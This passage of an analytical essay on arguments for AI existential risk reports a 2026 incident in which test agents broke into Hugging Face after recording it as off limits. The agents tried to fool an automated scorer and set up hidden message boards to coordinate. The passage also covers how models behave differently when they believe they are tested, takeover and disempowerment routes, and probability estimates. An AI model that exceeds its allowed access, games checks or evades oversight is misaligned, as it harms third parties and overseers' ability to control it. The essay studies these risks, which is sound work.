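*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, warns against reading too much into such transcripts. It compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and some researchers believed she had invented a word. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim had mostly copied his teachers' signs to get rewards. The paper argues that AI researchers likewise rely on striking anecdotes, often omit control conditions, and describe behaviour in human terms without a theory of when those terms are justified.

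The criticism applies to some of the Hugging Face evidence. When an agent discovered the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!", which is what a person might write and is no evidence of excitement. But investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote them, and Hugging Face's own records confirm the break-in, so the case for misbehaviour doesn't depend on phrases like that. OpenAI later ran something like a control condition and found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems during ExploitGym when it used the instructions and software from its public products. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting and was not a fixed aim the models pursued everywhere. Even so, a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because a single agent was enough to start the message board.

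Breakthrough Journal, a magazine sceptical of predictions that technology will lead to catastrophe, argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. It says they had learned these tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards, and were then given impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a badly secured sandbox. It adds that every high-profile incident has involved tests designed to push models to their limits, and that no commercial model with reasonable safeguards has shown dangerous misalignment. It also calls the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. Classifying the first case as misuse resolves this objection.

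In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames OpenAI, calling the experiment reckless and negligent. He argues that the company took a common technology, added dangerous features and removed restrictions. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one gets through without crashing. He expects more "cyber mayhem" from such companies but no superintelligence.

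Both explanations are largely compatible with OpenAI's own account, and Newport is right that the attack was not a sign of superintelligence, since hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. But poor security explains only how the agents reached Hugging Face, not why they attacked it after recording that it was off limits. They did so because, as Breakthrough Journal says, training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. This is also what we would expect from premise 2, and it requires no more of a will than a chess program has.

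The argument for existential risk therefore requires only a system, with or without a will of its own, that keeps pursuing a badly specified task, finds new routes when people block the old ones, and is capable enough that they cannot stop it. The agents did the first two, and OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents fell well short of the third, because Hugging Face could lock them out and OpenAI could switch them off.

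The investigators also did not describe any agent fighting a shutdown. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some of the remaining agents noted that access had failed and decided to wait. An earlier attempt at correction had gone worse. On 6 July, after agents had taken over the service for installing software, OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. The impossible tasks remained, as did the training that made agents look for such routes.

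### From present models to more capable ones

The incident shows that AI systems can exceed their limits even when nobody has given them a drive to dominate or survive. One of the most experienced developers in the field gave these agents a limited task and explicit rules, and hundreds of them broke into a company anyway. LeCun thought only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. OpenAI did switch safeguards off, but it gave the agents the narrow goal of retrieving one piece of data.

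The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) describes how models from Anthropic and Meta also got past other organisations' security in 2026. These incidents don't show how often models misbehave, because nobody knows how many ordinary runs passed without trouble. Companies also look hardest for misbehaviour in tests that make it more likely. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, only about 1,200 used the message board, and most of the others may never have found it.

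Greater capability could raise or lower the rate. A more capable model may better understand what people meant, and o3 stopped resisting shutdown when its instructions became clear. But a more capable model can also work for longer and find more ways round an obstacle. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. Long projects depend on that persistence, so developers are unlikely to solve the problem by removing it.

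It will also become harder to tell whether the rate is rising or falling. The Hugging Face agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but they wrote very little about hiding from people and set out their plans in mostly readable English. Even so, making sense of one week's activity took about $400,000 worth of computing. A model that concealed its intentions from people would leave less evidence. Claude Opus 4 already behaved much better when it wrote that it was being tested. If future models misbehave less often in tests, developers may have aligned them better, or the models may have become better at recognising tests.

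Researchers can reduce this uncertainty while people can still check the results. They could give successive models the same tasks, some possible and some not, count attempts as well as successes, and vary whether the model has reason to think it is being watched. If misbehaviour fell from one model to the next in every condition, the case for premise 2 would weaken. If it fell only when models had reason to think they were being watched, good test results would be a reason for more concern. Neither result would show how a system behaves once it can stop people from correcting it, because no system today has been in that position. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Veiga cites, found early signs of some of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

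## How loss of control could become a permanent catastrophe

Premise 4 is that the result of losing control could be permanent. This needs its own argument, because an AI system can escape control without ending humanity. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's computers for about two days before the company locked them out. Even a system that nobody could shut down might do limited harm, like a computer worm that circulates for years unnoticed by most people.

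*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. In irreversible collapse, they survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Any other disaster is recoverable, so evidence that AI could cause a financial crash or a regional war is not yet evidence for premise 4. Supporting that premise also requires explaining why the damage would spread, why people could not stop it, and why the survivors could not recover.

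Some planners already treat loss of control as an emergency like any other. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines loss of control broadly enough to include cases in which people regain it. Planning a response makes sense only if that is sometimes possible.

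### A sudden takeover

In the sudden route, one AI system, or several working together, becomes so much more capable than everyone else that no one can stop it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to gain such an advantage and kill everyone.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses Bostrom's thought experiment about a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible to trace how loss of control could become permanent. The system takes over computers, which improve its planning, and then uses its better plans to gain factories and power supplies. Kasirzadeh points out that nothing would limit the system the way hunger reduces the number of predators when they eat too much of their prey, and that each gain would make it harder for people to intervene.

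A takeover of this kind would be permanent because a system able to defeat all opposition could also stop the survivors from trying again. People might survive, permanently disempowered, if keeping them alive took few of the system's resources or if its goals included some concern for them. Extinction becomes likely if the system has other uses for the land, energy and materials that people need and no reason to leave them enough.

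This route requires a lead that rivals cannot close, which is more likely if AI progress is explosive. It also requires that superior intelligence give the system power over the physical world. Kasirzadeh quotes Bostrom's 2002 warning that people might mistakenly give a superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate them, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Much of the criticism of the extinction claim concerns that assumption.

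### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to permanent catastrophe that needs no sudden jump in capability and no plot by machines. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions cannot work without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security forces, and they can refuse orders.

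If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies would no longer need people. Citizens could still vote, but a government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would lose little by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. They make a similar point about culture, where an ideology that destroys its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one without human followers.

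Competition drives companies and countries to hand control to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival that automates. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, with no unintended goals (premise 2) and no resistance to being shut down. People could switch off any single system but not all of them together, just as no country today could switch off its electricity grid for good.

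Governments may not be able to restrain the economy, or voters to restrain governments, because a remedy in one place can increase dependence in another, Kulveit and colleagues argue. For example, if AI takes most jobs, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve poverty, but it would leave citizens relying on the state's payments when the state no longer relies on their taxes.

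Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's total income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, with AI systems directing the rest of the spending. People would be twice as rich but would direct 2% of spending instead of all of it. This relative disempowerment might feel like prosperity. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet basic needs, for example because AI systems with 49 times as much to spend outbid them for land and energy. They argue that this could end in extinction.

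The weakest part of the argument is the point of no return. People would have to let the handover continue for years while they could still reverse it, and Kulveit and colleagues list where any threshold lies as an open research question. Their historical comparisons also support relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, as evidence that owning capital is not enough to keep power. In that case power passed to other people, and few of the aristocrats starved.

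Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their scenarios, he argues, every feedback makes matters worse. He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause political conflict before the AI arrives. Early signs of such a reaction include Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

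Kulveit and colleagues discuss opposition but expect it to lose. They think companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that the more a restriction costs, the more people will gain by evading it. Limits in one country would leave it poorer than its rivals, so they think that without international agreement, most limits would be stopgaps. Jedlička shows that the outcome is less certain than they suggest, but not that the opposition would win. A serious conflict might even lead governments to hand military functions to AI sooner.

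### Accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh calls the sudden route "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative route doesn't require a superintelligent system or any single harm that threatens humanity by itself.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what is happening, so governments struggle to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

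Whether small harms add up in this way depends on how quickly society repairs them. Suppose each shock does 10 units of damage. If people repair half of all the outstanding damage before the next shock, the total never rises above 20 units. If they repair only a tenth, it climbs towards 100. Kasirzadeh argues that damage also slows repairs, because it harms the institutions that would carry them out. This is plausible, but she doesn't show that repair would become too slow. Jedlička's complaint about missing opposition applies here too, although Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries.

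She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a collapse in one region can quickly spread worldwide, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a disaster could reach everywhere, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards. Most countries recovered from the pandemic, and the most isolated communities would be the least affected by a global collapse.

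The accumulative route is therefore a better argument for a very large catastrophe than for a permanent one. Kasirzadeh herself allows for a weaker version that claims only catastrophic risk. Accumulated harms could still contribute to a permanent outcome by leaving people too divided to resist a takeover or reverse a gradual handover. Safety tests on individual models would miss much of this danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which groups the gradual and accumulative routes together, concludes that much of the protection would have to come later, from managing how AI spreads through society and meeting the needs of the people it displaces.

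### The RAND study of extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count scenarios in which society collapsed but some people survived.

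The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon, some people would most likely survive and might rebuild. They considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought people would survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. However, an AI that secretly organised the production of much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

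Their hypothesis therefore did not hold up well. They began as sceptics and found two threats out of three that could in principle kill everyone, though they thought either would be immensely difficult to carry out. They also identified four things an AI would need:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
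- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But an AI could seek human extinction as a means to another goal. It could also cause extinction without intending to, as people have done to many other species, mainly by taking their land. To do the same to us, an AI would need an enormous industry of its own, so this could happen only after it had taken over much of the economy.

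The study examined only three known threats, so its results provide little evidence about technologies that nobody has invented yet. It also counted only complete extinction, so the results don't rule out permanent disempowerment. To kill everyone, an AI would have to find the last isolated community, but it could leave that community alone and still stay in charge.

### Physical barriers

The Hugging Face agents could do everything they needed by sending instructions to computers. Most ways of killing large numbers of people also require materials, machinery, transport and human workers, who may notice what they are being asked to do and refuse. Each step takes time and can fail. A plan with ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has only about an 11% chance of succeeding overall. A system that could retry failed steps would have a better chance, unless a failure alerted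 people.

Current systems are a long way from overcoming these barriers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better before it could cause a loss of control: plan autonomously over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist shutdown. The RAND team's list includes some of these abilities and adds surviving without people. People still provide the electricity, spare parts and repairs that data centres need, so a system that killed its maintenance workers before it could replace them would soon stop working.

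These barriers may weaken as people automate more physical work. RAND researchers warn policymakers that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from embodying AI-enabled adversaries. RAND has also examined a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. The gradual route could make the sudden one easier, because an AI would not have to build a self-sufficient industry in secret if companies had already built one.

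### Predicting a stronger player

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is worried about AI but doubts that it could cause extinction. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction a few months later. At the time he described how people might use AI to manipulate markets, leading to another country being blamed and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added, as quoted in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. According to the RAND team's analysis, some people would probably survive even that war.

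In September 2026 Marcus returned to the subject in the essay *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. He argued that nobody has justified the step from an AI with a motive and superintelligence to the annihilation of humanity. Readers who agree with him often ask for an example. One commenter on *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a LessWrong reply to the RAND study, said that it "could have done with a concrete example".

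Yudkowsky and others reply that a person can expect a stronger player to win without predicting the winning move. A beginner playing the best chess program can be sure of losing but cannot say how. If he could predict the program's moves, he would play as well as it does. Similarly, people cannot list the plans a superintelligence might think of, and their failure to find a good one is weak evidence that none exists. Finding a flaw in one plan does not rule out the others, and the system would need only one that worked. A detailed answer might also help someone who wanted to carry it out, which is a practical reason to stay vague.

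This is a fair reply to anyone who argues that extinction must be impossible because they cannot think of a way to cause it. It is also fair once there is independent evidence that the system is stronger in the relevant contest. The beginner can be confident that the program will win because it has beaten thousands of better players under the same rules and with the same pieces.

The more skilled player does not always win, though. A careful child can draw with anyone at noughts and crosses, because no strategy beats correct play. A chess master who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player. An AI might start with far fewer resources than humanity, and killing everyone might be much harder than winning a war. Whether the world is more like chess or noughts and crosses is an empirical question that a beginner's certain defeat at chess can't settle.

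The reply that a superintelligence would find a way makes the extinction claim untestable when people use it against every obstacle, such as isolated communities, slow factories and the need for maintenance workers. They would reach the same conclusion whether the RAND team had found a hundred workable scenarios or none.

People who rely on the reply could avoid this by stating in advance what would change their minds. Researchers could, for example, put successive AI models in simulated contests against people who start with more money, equipment or information, and measure how large a disadvantage each model can overcome. If that disadvantage kept growing as the models became more capable, the result would support the comparison with chess. If it levelled off while the models kept improving in other ways, resources would matter more than Yudkowsky assumes. Governments could also track how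 much of the supply chain for electricity and computer chips would keep running without human workers. As long as that share is small, a system that killed everyone would also cut off the electricity and chips it needs to survive.

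## How probable the catastrophe is, and what the estimates are worth

Premise 5 depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, which premises 1 to 4 leave open. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. People who put a number on the probability of catastrophe, informally called p(doom), either estimate each step towards it separately or make one overall judgement.

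### A calculation in six steps

The best-known step-by-step estimate is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about existential risks. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. He estimated the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

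| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
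| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But he gave step 3 only 40% because developers might need only a system that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, and because they should find many faults in testing. On step 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

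Small disagreements about the probability of each step make a large difference to the result. Someone who gives every step 90% gets a total of 53%, while 80% gives 26% and 50% gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step that seems likely to them deserves 80% or 90%.

The calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree. Developers already sell AI agents that plan and act, so a reader today might treat the first two steps as nearly certain by 2070. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, that raises the total to about 10%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about whether alignment is hard and whether people can contain the failures.

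### How multiplication can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance and share a cause, so that either both happen or neither does. The chance of both is 50%, but someone who ignores the connection will multiply and get 25%.

This mistake is easy to make with Carlsmith's step 5. That step applies only if alignment has proved hard, companies have used unsafe systems anyway, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. People in that world have already failed to act on several warnings, so they are more likely than we are to fail again. A reader who pictures today's governments responding to the disaster will estimate too low a probability.

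The number of steps also affects the estimate, because people hesitate to call anything more than 95% certain. If somebody divides a nearly inevitable event into ten steps and cautiously gives each one a 90% chance, the event appears to have only about a 35% chance. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

A catastrophe could also happen by another route, such as gradual disempowerment, which could occur even if alignment turned out to be easy. If a second, independent route also had a 5% chance, the combined risk would be almost 10%. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that skip one of his steps.

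These corrections all raise the estimate, but Carlsmith also has a reason to lower it. He suspects that detailed pictures of the future like this one generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Using fewer steps doesn't solve the problem, because people making a single overall guess can overlook how many things have to go wrong.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* puts the risk at about 1.6% but warns that such averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy and the risk is 0.5%, and a 10% chance that it is hard and the risk is 50%. The average is about 5.5%, which is far from the risk in either case. Somebody who has to act without knowing which case is true should still use the average, but the example shows how valuable it would be to find out.

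### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. This question had no time limit. Other participants answered a version limited to the next 100 years, and their mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

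AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. The median estimate doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%.

The doubling may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%.

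Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and they may not be typical. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 34% rather than 51%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 68%. AI Impacts also thinks the survey under-represents staff at frontier developers, because these companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled.

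Another reason for caution is that researchers' forecasts depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but probably not by enough to justify a gap of 56 years. The forecasts of extinction may be sensitive to wording too.

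Estimates also depend on how severe an event must be to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. A loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina passed, so these results sound far more alarming than those of AI Impacts.

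*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of giving AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% figure matches the latest median from human researchers, but it is not independent of their estimates, because language models learn from text in which people discuss these surveys and the arguments behind them.

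### Forecasting tournaments and panels

AI researchers know about AI but have no special training in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute. The participants made forecasts, discussed them in stages and tried to persuade one another.

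The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion changed few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute later gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work through their reasons. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

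Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more so. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that superforecasters were wrong again in 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems that year.

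These failures are a reason to distrust the 0.38%, but we can't correct for them simply by scaling it up. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow. The estimate rose to 10% if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. This fivefold difference is far too small to explain the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups, so most of their disagreement must be about alignment, control and what happens after control is lost.

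The figures in the table refer to different events and deadlines, so they don't measure the same risk:

| Who made the estimate | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
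| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

Permanent disempowerment without mass death would count only in the first two rows. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would count only in the last two.

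### Forecasts by AI

AI systems now make forecasts too. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, uses such systems to predict disasters caused by AI. Its forecasts, which the economist Tim Harford reported in the Financial Times the same month, put the chance that AI would kill roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

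The project also forecasts smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, and people can check those forecasts within a few years. If they proved accurate, that would be some reason to trust the method. But *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, argues that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, and would reflect only current technology. Small disasters might come mostly from faulty software, and extinction from a system that people cannot correct. The number of small disasters would then be of little use for estimating the risk of extinction.

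The competition results came from questions that had answers within months. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first, and estimates of AI risk depend on many of these. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute also said that an AI forecaster told to assume rapid AI progress gives higher answers to every question about AI without really working out what would follow. An AI system's forecasts of extinction are therefore no better supported by its record than a superforecaster's are.

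### What insiders said in autumn 2026

After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, several other researchers publicly stated how worried they were. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

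*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, in a statement that gave no time frame. It also cites a report by BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

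The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no probability and warned of a different event, loss of control, which people might survive. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported on 10 September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Journalists and readers easily lose these details. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes a forecast of more than 10% by the next football World Cup to an Anthropic whistleblower. This appears to combine Hubinger's probability, which covered ten years, with Coxon's warning, which gave no probability, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. If the same yearly risk continued until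 2100, the total would be about 54%. Hubinger's estimate implies neither figure, because the danger could be concentrated in the few years when AI first surpasses people.

Across a longer period, prominent people's estimates vary enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists LeCun at under 0.01%, Bengio at 20%, Yudkowsky at over 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. If each of Carlsmith's six steps were equally probable, LeCun's 0.01% would require about 22% per step and Yudkowsky's 95% about 99%. LeCun could therefore reach his estimate through ordinary doubts about every step, provided that these doubts are independent, while Yudkowsky has to be almost certain of every step or believe that many different routes lead to catastrophe.

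### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these probabilities because they are not based on a validated method. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when p(doom) was in the news.

A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which are rare, by counting small impacts and using physics to work out how often bigger ones occur. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we have neither similar cases nor a reliable theory for extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, which others have reason to trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

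They also show that even an excellent record would reveal little about a forecaster's skill with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the first forecaster would score better. So somebody could have an excellent record on elections and still exaggerate a tiny risk ten-thousandfold.

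A forecaster's track record cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Larger estimates are easier to check, because if a forecaster repeatedly gives 10% to events that never happen, a few dozen forecasts will begin to expose the mistake. The lack of similar cases is a more serious difficulty, since someone who is well calibrated on elections may still be badly wrong about AI.

In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Freitas Groff tried to find similar cases anyway, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. His starting estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted these cases. Comparisons are therefore possible, but the choice of comparison can change the estimate more than a thousandfold, which largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

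The main reply is that governments have to act on somebody's judgement even where nobody can count past cases. Carlsmith similarly writes that our actions often express bets about the future even if we make no explicit forecast. Whether a government restricts AI or leaves it alone, it is betting on whether the risk is large enough to justify restricting it, even if it refuses to state a probability.

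Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides do not have an equal burden of proof. In a liberal democracy, they argue, people who want the state to limit others' freedom must give reasons that those people could reasonably accept. This is a serious argument about who has to justify a policy, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. They also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

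Stating a number also makes it easier to find out who was wrong, as a Metaculus product manager argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. A forecast of a particular event by a particular date can be proved wrong, unlike a claim that the risk is "serious". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, but people could check some of the earlier steps, such as whether power-seeking AI ever does a trillion dollars of damage.

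Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it is often unclear whether a p(doom) includes the precautions people will take. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were sure that a planned mission would deflect it, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Similarly, two people who agree about the technology might give AI a p(doom) of 2% and 20% because the first expects strict regulation and the second expects none. Williams's reported figure avoids this confusion because it comes with an explicit assumption about regulation.

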